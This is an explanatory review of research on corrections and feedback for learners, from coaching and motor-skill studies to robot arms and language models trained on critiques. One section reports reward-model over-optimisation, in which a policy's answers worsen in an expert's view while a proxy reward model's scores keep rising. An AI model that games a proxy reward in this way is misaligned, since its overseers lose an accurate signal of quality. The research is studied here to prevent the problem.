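### Correcting a larger share of attempts

*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) varied how often a system received corrections and then tested it without any. This is the closest AI counterpart to the experiments on human coaching, although the corrections were signals from a program, not speech.

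The learners controlled simulated arms from two robots, a small humanoid called NAO and a larger KUKA arm, and had to move the hand to a target. After each movement, the program checked with a fixed probability whether the hand had moved further from the target. If it had, the learner undid the movement and tried another. The researchers tried eleven probabilities from 0 to 99%, with 20 learners at each setting for each arm.

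The table shows how the share of missed targets changed, in percentage points, compared with learners that were never corrected. It uses each group's best result during training. A dash means no significant difference.

| Arm | 30% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, two joints | −3.3 | −4.0 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| NAO, four joints | – | – | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| KUKA, two joints | −5.2 | −4.3 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
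| KUKA, four joints | – | – | – | +2.1 |
| KUKA, seven joints | −5.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 | −1.8 |

Moderate correction helped three of the arms and harmed none. Almost constant correction harmed the two arms with four joints, and could do far more damage partway through training. When the fastest learners on the seven-joint arm were missing only 10% of targets, those with 99% correction were missing 80.7 percentage points more than those with none. The learners with 99% correction later caught up and finished slightly ahead, so frequent correction mainly delayed their learning.

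Harnack and colleagues suggest that frequent correction makes practice too easy. If the program undoes nearly every bad movement, the learner seldom sees what follows from one, yet it must handle those situations alone in the test. The best correction rates early in training made the task only a little easier, with an untrained learner still failing 78% to 95% as often as usual. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results for these five arms, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

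The researchers also tried changing the correction rate during training. On the two-joint KUKA arm, raising the rate from zero to 50% and then 99% produced both fast early learning and good final performance. This reverses the faded schedules that coaches use with people, in which corrections become less frequent. But the researchers already knew how this arm responded to each rate, and on the four-joint NAO arm the best rate fell as training went on. They had also tuned the learning settings for learners without corrections, which may have put frequent correction at a disadvantage.

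People seem to correct robots at a moderate rate when the choice is left to them. In *MILE* (2025), people who were free to decide when and how often to take over a robot did so about 30–40% of the time. Harnack and colleagues found no significant harm at those rates for any arm at any stage, although taking over a robot differs from undoing its last movement.

There seems to be no equivalent experiment with spoken or written corrections. Xi, He and colleagues (2024) come close in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained agents in four simulated environments with a comment at every step, such as "You seem to be heading away from the right route", and varied the frequency of comments only in the tests. The agents did better the more comments they received. Without comments, they did about as well as agents that had trained without language, and sometimes better. Training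 with constant comments therefore had not made them worse at working alone, but much of their extra skill appeared only when they received comments.

The total number of corrections matters too, and later ones add less. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) used human interventions to train a model that guides a robot's otherwise fixed policy. The average success rate on four tasks was 69% without this guidance, 78.5% after ten attempts with interventions, and 90.5% after fifty. The last ten of those fifty attempts added 1.5 percentage points.

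### Knowing when to stay silent

More corrections also mean more chances to make things worse. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, depending on the person and task.

*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a corrector, an AI model that watches a robot's camera images, predicts whether speaking will help, and gives the robot new instructions as it works. The robot is controlled by a VLA, or vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In one test, a person took a green cube back out of the container where the robot had correctly put it. The corrector told the robot to put the cube in the blue bin, and the robot recovered. Without the corrector, the robot put the cube in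 the wrong place.

To train the corrector, Jeong and colleagues tried 16 variations of each sequence of instructions on the robot and kept the one that raised success most. But new instructions sometimes made the robot worse, for example when it misinterpreted the wording. So they trained a predictor to estimate how much the corrector would change the chance of success, based on the task and the first camera image. The corrector gives new instructions only if this estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise the robot keeps its original instruction for the whole attempt.

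They set the threshold with a method called conformal prediction. They collected cases in which the corrector had done harm, and chose a threshold that was higher than the estimates for about 90% of them. If new cases come from the same distribution, this guarantees that

$$P(\text{corrector speaks}\mid\text{speaking does harm})\le 0.10$$

The table gives the results in simulation.

| When the corrector speaks | Speaks in harmful cases | Speaks in helpful cases | Robot's success |
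|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 100% | 70.9% |
| When the estimate is zero or higher | 38.9% | 70.2% | 75.0% |
| When the estimate is above the threshold | 9.3% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

On a real robot arm, the threshold cut the rate of harmful interventions from 61.1% to 2.2%, and the corrector still spoke in nearly all the cases where speaking helped. In simulation, it stayed silent in 58% of attempts. The published rates imply that speaking would have done harm in about 44% of the simulated cases, which is a lot for a corrector trained specifically for this robot. However, most of the improvement in success came from giving the corrector the option to stay silent. The stricter threshold prevented many more harmful interventions but raised the success rate by only one more point, so the average harm must have been modest.

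Whether Jeong and colleagues' corrector speaks depends on whether a remark will help, whereas a coach who gives bandwidth feedback responds to the size of the error. A robot that has never learned to pour may make a huge error that no remark can fix. People can learn from a coach's silence, but the robot's weights never change in this experiment, so it learns nothing from silence or speech. The experiment therefore shows how to choose corrections that help now, which may not be the ones that would teach the most.

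Similar rules can determine when to help a model during training. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model hints only when all its attempts at a problem earn the same score and so teach it nothing. In *ADHint* (2025), adjusting hints to the difficulty of the problem worked better than gradually reducing them on a fixed schedule. Hints come before the answer and corrections come after it, but a corrector could decide when to speak in the same way.

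### How long to wait between updates

A developer who collects corrections has to decide when to train on them. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) lists three simple options: training after a fixed time, a certain number of tasks, or a certain number of human interventions.

Waiting too long is risky when the corrections train a reward model, as Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, demonstrate. They used a strong language model in place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 criticised short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 criticised plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each critique came with a score out of 100. Scoring every answer this way would be too expensive with real experts, so a weaker reward model, based on the same model as the policy, did most of the scoring. The training ran in a loop:

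1. The expert criticises a batch of the policy's current answers.
2. The developer uses the critiques to update the reward model, either by changing its prompt or by fine-tuning it.
3. The policy trains on the reward model's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert criticises a new batch, and the loop starts again.

Without updates, the policy's answers improved at first and then got worse in the expert's opinion, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. This is over-optimisation. Ye and Benton approximate the change in the expert's average score after a training step as

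$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an answer, $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is how far the reward model scores it above the average for the same prompt, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The expert's score should rise as long as the two tend to prefer the same answers. But training produces answers increasingly unlike those the reward model learned to judge, and the agreement weakens. In practice the formula was too optimistic and often predicted gains while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton think this is partly because stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long.

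Each method was judged by how much of the performance gap it recovered. The gap is the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories means a gain of about 31 points. The table shows the share recovered and the reduction in expert samples compared with direct training.

| How the developer updates the reward model | Stories | Research plans |
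|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| Changing the prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Changing the reward model's prompt needed the fewest critiques but achieved little after the first update. For research plans, it did no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. More frequent updates would probably not have helped, because each new prompt changed the reward model's judgement so little. Fine-tuning worked much better, and reasonable changes to the number of steps between updates made little difference.

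Some updating was still necessary. When Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy from scratch, reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round did not. The later reward models' training data included answers from a partly trained policy. It also included more critiques, which may explain some of their advantage.

Written feedback allowed a longer wait between updates. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. With the same amount of data, a reward model trained on full critiques could go 800 steps between updates and still recover the full gap. Another version learned equally well from critiques with or without scores. The critiques may not explain the whole difference, because the models trained on them also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, while the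 model trained on scores alone did not.

These experiments involved far more feedback than one person could give. Even the lightest fine-tuning for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more in each round. Fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the reward model agree less with the expert. The experiments with simulated users showed that a single user's corrections can change an assistant's style much sooner when they train the policy directly.

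### What updates do to earlier abilities

Each update can also damage abilities the model already has. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, measured this in 1,200 training runs in which two small language models learned five tasks by self-distillation. They recorded each model's gain on the new task and the change in its scores on five general tests, including tests of knowledge and instruction following. They call the second measure "retention", which is unrelated to the retention tests used with people.

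Every run started from the original model and taught it one task, so the study can't show how damage builds up over many rounds of correction. It does show what happens within a round when the teacher changes along with the student. The teacher can stay fixed, or move towards the student after each training step:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

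Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the teacher follows the student. The teacher lags about fifty steps behind when $\alpha$ is 0.02 and about four when it is 0.25. A teacher that follows can use what the student has learned, but it also copies the student's mistakes and reinforces them.

Qwen2.5-7B learned more from a moving teacher than from a fixed one at every rate up to 0.10, and the median drop on the general tests was less than half a point. In one task, the model had to do arithmetic in base nine without being told the base. A well-chosen rate for the teacher raised the score on this task by 42.0 points and lowered scores elsewhere by 0.6 points. But at a rate of 0.25, the model was no better at any of the tasks than before training, and it was worse at some. The other model, Ministral 3 3B, did best at 0.05 and lost more of its general ability as the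 rate rose.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same worked answers usually taught the new task best, but in those cases scores on the general tests fell by 3 to 21 points. Self-distillation is therefore safer for a system that trains on corrections often. Still, a loss of half a point per round would come to ten points after twenty rounds if the losses simply added up. Zuin and colleagues did not test whether they do.

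### Time without a corrector

A system that will eventually work alone probably needs to practise without corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares automatic corrections that stop partway through training with corrections that continue throughout. When corrections continued, the robot's success peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell. The paper suggests that the robot came to depend on the corrections, or that the correction program instead wrongly classified small movements as stalls and kept interrupting.

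*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives human operators a schedule for correcting a robot. The operator guides the robot through the first three to five attempts, then lets it explore, even when it goes badly wrong. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator steps in earlier on the next attempt. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The schedule is offered as practical advice and isn't compared with others, but it avoids correcting mistakes that the robot might soon fix by itself.

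The amount of help is only a rough guide to how well a system will do alone. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures a language model's reliance on a hint by comparing the probability of its successful answers with and without the hint. If $\rho$ is the average logarithm of that ratio, then

$$P(\text{success alone})\ge P(\text{success with hint})\,e^{-\rho}$$

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with hints. If $\rho$ is 0.5, it will succeed at least 49% of the time without them, but if $\rho$ is 2, the guaranteed minimum is 11%. Two models could receive hints equally often and still have minimums this far apart.

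### Letting the system ask

The system could also decide when it needs feedback. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained language models to do this in conversations with a teacher model. The teacher had access to the right answer or the results of running the student model's code. The student had up to four turns to solve a problem and earned a reward only if it succeeded. The reward was smaller if it took longer.

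This training alone did little to make the student ask questions, so the researchers added an earlier stage called Q-priming. They took conversations in which the student had answered wrongly and replaced some of its answers with useful questions. They replaced an answer at turn $t$ with probability $0.75^t$, so questions were most common early in the conversation. The student wrote the questions itself, with temporary access to the teacher's private information.

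Cook and colleagues then tested the model on problems that a simulated user revealed one piece at a time. After both stages of training, the model made far fewer premature attempts to answer and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question. The simulated user revealed another piece every turn whether or not the model asked, so asking may have helped mainly by stopping the model from answering too soon. A real person might also lose patience with a model that asked so often.

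Feedback training improved accuracy on these piecemeal problems even without Q-priming. The main model, Gemma-3-12B, solved 62.7% of the mathematics problems before training, 63.7% after reinforcement learning on single answers, and 69.9% after reinforcement learning with feedback. Feedback training had this advantage only in conversations; when the model saw the whole problem at once, the two kinds of training gave almost the same result, 94.4% and 94.1%.

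The skill also carried over between subjects. A model trained with feedback on mathematics made better use of feedback on code than one trained on single answers, although their first attempts were about equally good. Training on code likewise helped with mathematics. On piecemeal coding problems, training with feedback on mathematics clearly improved accuracy, while training on single mathematics answers raised it only from 51.5% to 51.6%.

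## What should a correction say for the lesson to last?

When a trainee waiter spills coffee, a colleague can report the result ("you spilled some"), describe the faulty movement ("you let the mug tilt") or say how to fix it ("bring your elbow in"). Researchers who study movement call information about the outcome "knowledge of results" and information about the movement "knowledge of performance".

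A correction given to a person should at least make clear which way to change. Beyond that, the evidence for any particular wording is weaker than many coaches believe. Language models fix their answers more often when the correction includes the fix, but researchers have seldom tested whether this makes the lesson last.

### Results, faults and remedies

*The Relative Effects of Four Types of Information Presentation* (Kernodle, 1988) compared these kinds of remark in people learning the overarm throw. Some people were told only the results of their throws. Others watched videos of their throws with no guidance, with cues about what to look at, or with instructions for correcting their errors. Judges rated the form of those who got instructions significantly higher than anyone else's. Cues also helped, but video without guidance did no better than being told the results, presumably because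 a beginner who watches a bad throw doesn't know which part of it is bad.

Throwing distances did not differ significantly between groups, although people given cues or instructions tended to throw further as time went on. So the cues and instructions changed people's form, but it isn't clear that they changed how far the ball went. The form ratings may also overstate how much the instructions helped, because the instructions told people to do what the judges were looking for.

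The best correction may depend on the learner's skill. According to *Technology-assisted training of arm-hand skills in stroke*, a review for designers of rehabilitation equipment, novices seem to gain more from being told both what went wrong and how to fix it, while advanced learners seem to need only the first. This is plausible, since an experienced waiter who hears "it's tilting" already knows what to do.

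The evidence from schools is less clear. Zhou, Shao and Wang (2021), in *Effects of Feedback on Students' Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education*, reviewed 23 studies and rated 15 of them low quality. Feedback worked better than no feedback in 10 of the 13 studies that compared the two. But of the studies that compared specific information with praise or simple correction, four favoured the information and three found no significant difference. The task also matters. In *A Study on the Effects of Different Self‐Controlled Feedback Methods*, table tennis players who had received comments on their movement, video or both did better than a control group at complex serves a day later, but not significantly better at simple ones.

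### "Too far" teaches, "miss" may not

St. Germain et al. found no benefit from letting learners choose their feedback, but they also varied what the feedback contained. They had 228 people swing a lever out and back with their arm hidden from view, trying to reverse direction at exactly 40 degrees, 225 milliseconds after starting. Each person made 72 practice attempts and got feedback on 24 of them. One group saw their exact errors in degrees and milliseconds, another saw only the direction of each error, such as "too far" or "too fast", and a third saw only "hit" or "miss".

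The next day, without feedback, people who had seen exact errors or directions were more accurate than before they practised, while people who had seen only "hit" or "miss" had not improved. Exact figures had no clear advantage over directions, although people who got only directions felt less competent. This is encouraging for casual correction, because someone in a kitchen can easily say "a bit to the left" but can rarely say how many degrees a mug is tilting.

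The failure of "hit" or "miss" is less general than it looks. A hit required zero error, so the 76 people in that experiment hit the angle only six times in about 5,500 attempts. They saw "miss" almost every time, whatever they did. The information in a message with two possible values, of which one has probability $p$, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If "too far" and "too short" are equally likely, each message carries one bit. When only six of 5,500 attempts are hits, "hit" or "miss" carries about 0.01 bits on average. A colleague who says "wrong" only when coffee spills on the floor gives much more information than that. St. Germain et al. note that people have learned other movements from hit-or-miss feedback, and suggest that a range of acceptable error or more practice might have helped.

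### Mentioning only the key faults

A coach also has to decide which faults to mention. In the acrobatics experiment by Sadowski and colleagues, boys who heard only about key errors did better, and their lead lasted a week. Some of the same researchers later ran a similar experiment on the balance beam, reported in *Enhancing the learning of sports skills through verbal feedback* (Niźnikowski, Arnista and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen gymnasts aged about fourteen practised a round-off into a back somersault 270 times over six weeks. After every three attempts, a coach told half of them about all their errors and the other half only about errors in key body positions.

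Judges gave the key-error group higher scores immediately after training. A week later, the two groups' scores were level. Niźnikowski and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that the key-error group did better on both tests, and they advise coaches to concentrate on key errors. Their figures don't support that advice if the goal is lasting learning. Eight gymnasts per group is too few to rule out a real benefit, but the case for key errors is weaker than it was after the first experiment.

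### Should the learner think about the wrist or the mug?

"Keep your wrist straight" gives the waiter what researchers call an internal focus, on the body, while "keep the mug level" gives an external focus, on the effect of the movement. In experiments published in 1998, Gabriele Wulf and colleagues found that people learned to use a ski simulator better when they focused on its wheels rather than their feet. Dozens of studies reported similar results, and coaches and therapists now widely recommend an external focus.

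Seven meta-analyses supported instructions that encourage an external focus of attention. *Reporting bias, not external focus* (McKay, Corson and colleagues) reanalysed the data from the most comprehensive one and reached the opposite conclusion. The original analysis estimated the benefit for learning at 0.58 standard deviations. Correcting for the selective reporting of favourable results reduced that estimate to 0.15 in retention tests and 0.09 in transfer tests. The estimated benefit during performance fell from 0.26 to 0.01.

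Nobody knows exactly which results went unpublished, so McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models with different assumptions about this and gave more weight to those that explained the data best. The original analysis had checked for publication bias by setting aside the significant results that favoured an external focus, and the rest still showed a benefit. But this check works only if the remaining results were all equally likely to be published. If journals preferred results that just missed significance, or disliked results that favoured an internal focus, the remaining results would be biased too.

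The correction is convincing for performance, where the data were 5.75 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it wasn't. For retention the ratio was only 1.3, which is weak evidence either way, so a small lasting benefit is possible. The results also varied between experiments more than chance would explain, and an external focus may help in situations that researchers haven't yet identified. Until they identify them, a coach may as well use whichever wording the learner understands more easily.

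### What chat users say without being asked

People who use chat assistants rarely think about how to word a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' unprompted feedback. They read 223 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection, and found feedback in 77.

| What the user does | Example | Cases |
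|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Says the answer is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | "You're wrong" | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the assistant | "Thank you" | 9 |

Users both pointed out an error and said something about how to fix it in only 18 of the 92 critical remarks. A rephrased request can also contain information about what went wrong, but a system has to infer it by comparing the two requests. A language model that searched the same conversations for feedback found only 58 of the 101 cases, and more than half of the passages it picked out were not feedback, according to the researchers.

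Don-Yehiya and colleagues then trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained models' answers to those of the original versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. However, the original versions had no assistant training, so training on almost any decent answers would probably have helped. The experiment also left out users' critical remarks, so it did not test learning from corrections.

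### How much detail a model needs

Two years later, the same researchers tested how much a remark's value depends on its detail. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had another model plant an error in each answer. The second model swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a command meant to delete inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account.

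For each error, the same model wrote three short remarks in the style of a lazy user. One gave the fix ("You put < instead of >"), one pointed to the problem ("Check your if statement"), and one said only that the answer was wrong ("Nope"). A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then revised the wrong answers with or without a remark. The table shows the percentage of errors they fixed, as judged by a stronger model that had the fix.

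| Remark in the context | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| "Wrong" | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| The problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| The remedy | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Each increase in detail helped both models, but it helped the small one much more. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the small model, 42.7% without a remark and 77.9% with the remedy, but the gain is over 30 points either way. The pattern resembles the advice about novices and experts, in that a capable model can usually find the error by itself while a weaker one needs to be told the answer.

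Even without a remark, the models had instructions to look for gaps and inaccuracies, so "Wrong" added only that an error definitely existed. That may sometimes be worse than no remark at all. In a separate breakdown for the large model, repairs of swapped causes and effects fell from 84.8% to 79.6% with "Wrong", although this rests on about 100 questions and could be chance.

The benefit of detail is consistent with the robot experiments. OLAF gained much more from a detailed remark than from a short one, and CoachSI's robot gained much more from hearing the right next step than from hearing its task paraphrased. But the experiment that produced the percentages changed no weights, so they show only which remarks best fix the current answer.

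Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They kept only remarks that would improve the answer for anybody who asked the same question. They excluded, for example, a follow-up saying that a requested pasta recipe should be vegan. The large model dealt with the complaint in 70% of cases without the user's remark and 89% with it. The small model did so in 26% of cases without the remark and 53% with it.

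These figures are much less reliable than the ones for planted errors, because there was no known right answer to check against. The judge model decided whether each revision did what the user had asked, and people often disagreed with its decisions. Cohen's kappa measures such agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge and the person agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations, based on 63 examples. Real remarks probably help, since a model that has read a request is more likely to fulfil it, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

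### How a useful correction can look useless

An earlier study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), had found little value in real users' complaints. For conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, GPT-4o-mini wrote two replacements, one with the complaint in its context and one from the original question alone. A reward model preferred the answer informed by the complaint only 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

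Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 replacements of each kind. Training on answers informed by complaints gave better results than training on answers written from scratch in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four, by between 4 and 20 points. The researchers suggest that the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts when a request already spells out what the user wants. This could easily happen if a complaint reflects one person's taste. For example, the training data would pair the pasta question with a vegan recipe, even though the next person to ask might want bacon.

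Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judging instead. They gave a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of revisions without the user's remark and asked which was better. For the large model's revisions of planted errors, the judge chose the version written without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one written with feedback in 27.2%, and rated the rest as ties. Some of these choices may have been fair, because both versions had often fixed the error. So the researchers looked only at the 205 cases in which the version with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. The judge chose the corrected version in just 54.6% of them, and in 34% of the corresponding cases from real conversations.

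An experimenter who relied on such a judge could conclude that a correction did nothing, or even did harm, when it had fixed the only error. A developer who trained a model on the judge's verdicts would also teach it to prefer the uncorrected answer.

The judge seems to make some of its mistakes because it prefers polished writing. A model that has to improve an answer but can't find the error tends to tidy the style if it has no feedback, but makes more changes to the content when given feedback. When the judge compared an original answer with a version that differed in little but the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. It could evidently detect most of the errors, but overlooked them when the two answers also differed in style.

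The researchers' other explanation is that judges overlook errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error alone, and 72.2% if it needed feedback. Both explanations could be true, since an error that is hard to find is also easy to forget next to a well-formatted paragraph.

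This partly answers Liu and colleagues, whose 19% came from a reward model without access to the user's complaint. It doesn't explain why the complaint-informed answers won only 48% of the time when the reward model did have access, unless polish outweighed the complaint there too. The 34% figure for real conversations also depends on the measure with a kappa of 0.24, so in some of those cases the judge may have been right and the measure wrong. The 54.6% figure is much more reliable, and it is still bad.

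Neither side has shown how a model trained on corrections performs on a test more reliable than a judge model's rating. The closest evidence comes from Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose models became slightly better at following explicit instructions. A program can check whether a model followed those instructions, so a judge model's preference for polished prose can't explain the gains.

### Criticising only the step that went wrong

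The form of a critique can also determine which parts of an answer the model learns to change. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on hard math problems in three ways. One version was trained with GRPO, based only on whether each final answer was right. The other two were trained by self-distillation, from a teacher that was given either a complete reference solution or a critique of the model's own attempt. A larger model wrote the critique step by step, copying the steps that were right and replacing the first wrong one.

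Working without help, the model got 35.8% of answers right after training on critiques, 30.6% after training on reference solutions and 19.7% after training with GRPO.

Self-distillation changes each word's probability according to how much the extra text raises or lowers it, which explains why the critique worked differently from the reference solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a word in a correct step a probability of 0.6. The reference solution reaches the same result by another route and in other notation, so a teacher with that solution in its context gives the word only 0.3. The training signal is log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.7, which pushes the model away from a correct step. A critique that repeats the step might raise the probability to 0.9, giving a signal of about +0.4. If a word in the wrong step falls from 0.5 to 0.02 when the teacher has the repair in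 its context, the signal is about −3.2.

With a reference solution, then, the model learns from a mixture of real errors and differences in style. The critique concentrates the pressure on the error, and Kara and Ersoy found this pattern when they plotted the signals for individual solutions. The wording of the critique turned out to matter in ways that a human teacher might not expect:

- If the critic wrote "this step is correct" without repeating the step, the signal discouraged the correct words anyway.
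- If it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the signal encouraged the mistake.
- If it repeated the correct steps, left out the wrong one and continued from a corrected version, the signal encouraged the good steps and discouraged the error.

Kara and Ersoy suspect this happens because language models tend to copy text already in their context. If the context contains the mistake, the teacher becomes more likely to repeat it, and the correction that follows comes too late to stop this. They haven't shown this directly. The method also needs an attempt that is partly right. When the model ran out of room after a hopeless start, the critic had to write a whole new solution, and the signal became as diffuse as the one from a reference solution.

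The accuracy figures come from one model and 30 test problems, and the researchers reported each method's best score at any point in training, which tends to exaggerate results. In the comparison with GRPO, some of the 16.11 points may have nothing to do with critiques, because in both self-distilled versions the teacher had its "thinking" mode on and the student had it off. The same arrangement produced large gains in Qiu and Agarwal's experiments even when the teacher saw no solution. The 5.27 points are a fairer estimate of the effect of critiques, because both versions shared that arrangement, but on 30 problems a difference of this size is only suggestive.

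People who correct an assistant casually won't list everything it got right before saying what it got wrong. A developer could have a critic model add what they leave out, turning "step 3 has an error" into a full solution that keeps the first two steps and repairs the third. OLAF similarly rewrites only the last stretch of a robot's movement. The critic would have to be able to solve the problem itself, and Kara and Ersoy ensured this by leaving out the problems their critic couldn't solve.

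## Does the system learn the goal behind a correction?

A correction can include the right fix but not the reason for it. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug across a desk and somebody says "not near the laptop". The person may be worried about spills, may want nothing near the laptop, or may be using it and want the arm out of the way. Robots can now often infer the likely reason, largely because language models can predict what people usually mind. It is harder to show that a robot has learned the reason, since a robot following a different rule may behave identically in researchers' tests.

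### Three explanations for one remark

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation $h$ after the robot hears a remark:

$$P(h\mid\text{remark})=\frac{P(\text{remark}\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(\text{remark}\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot starts with a 50% probability that it should keep liquids away from the laptop and a 30% probability that it should keep everything away. The remaining 20% is for "obey this voice", where the person has no lasting rule and gives orders as they go. If the robot carries a mug near the laptop, a person with either lasting rule objects 80% of the time. If it carries a dry plate, a person who cares only about liquids objects 5% of the time, and a person who wants everything kept away still objects 80% of the time. A person with no lasting rule, who is just using the laptop, objects 70% of the time whatever the robot is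 carrying.

| Evidence so far | Keep liquids away | Keep everything away | Obey this voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| "Not near the laptop", about a mug | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| The same remark about a second mug | 52% | 31% | 16% |
| Two mugs, then the same remark about a dry plate | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| Two mugs, then silence as a dry plate goes by | 82% | 10% | 8% |

The odds between "liquids" and "everything" stay at five to three however often the person repeats the remark about mugs, because both explanations predict it equally well. The odds of "obey this voice" fall slowly, roughly halving after five mugs. One remark about a plate changes the odds far more, as does silence if the person is watching and would have spoken up.

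The plate barely helps separate "everything" from "obey this voice", since both predict an objection. An experimenter who wants to know which rule the robot has adopted can leave it alone with a mug. Suppose the experimenter starts with the probabilities in the third row, and that a robot with either lasting rule avoids the laptop in 90% of unsupervised trials, while a robot that only obeys the voice avoids it in 20%, by chance. If the robot carries the mug over the laptop, the probability that it only obeys the voice rises from 16% to 60%. If it goes around the laptop, that probability falls to 4%. The robot learns nothing about the person from this trial, because nobody is there to react.

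### Learning a reward from a push

Roboticists applied this kind of reasoning to physical corrections before they applied it to speech. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated a push as evidence about the person's hidden reward, a weighted sum of features minus a penalty for the effort the person has to make. The robot learns the weights as it works:

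1. The robot plans the path that scores best under its current weights.
2. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights to favour the person's path.
4. It plans again with the new weights.

The third step uses the rule

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\big[\Phi(\xi_{\text{person}})-\Phi(\xi_{\text{robot}})\big]$$

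where $\hat\theta$ is the robot's estimate of the weights, $\Phi$ adds up each feature along a path $\xi$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the person's path scores 0.3 higher on distance from the laptop and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the weight on that distance rises by 0.15.

One push can affect the rest of the task because the robot has changed its weights and not just its path. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path after each push needed more corrections. They also point out that a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to a second.

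Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. People used less force and spent less time correcting the learning arm than an arm that gave way and then returned to its original path. They also rated the learning arm much higher for understanding what they wanted, at 5.1 out of 7 against 1.7, but didn't find it any more predictable.

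This was a fairly easy test of goal inference, because the robot considered only two features in each task, and one of them was the feature people had to correct. In the laptop task, the robot only had to learn how much distance from the laptop mattered. It couldn't represent "liquids only" or "obey this voice", so it couldn't have inferred either one by mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that the robot already had the right features, and left open when it should apply a learned goal to a new task.

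With more features, a push becomes ambiguous. Someone pushing a cup down towards the table often tilts it by accident, and the robot may conclude that they want it tilted. A follow-up method from 2018, which Losey and colleagues describe in detail, changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most. In simulation, a clumsy person had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps with this method, and 5.24 when the robot learned from every feature at once.

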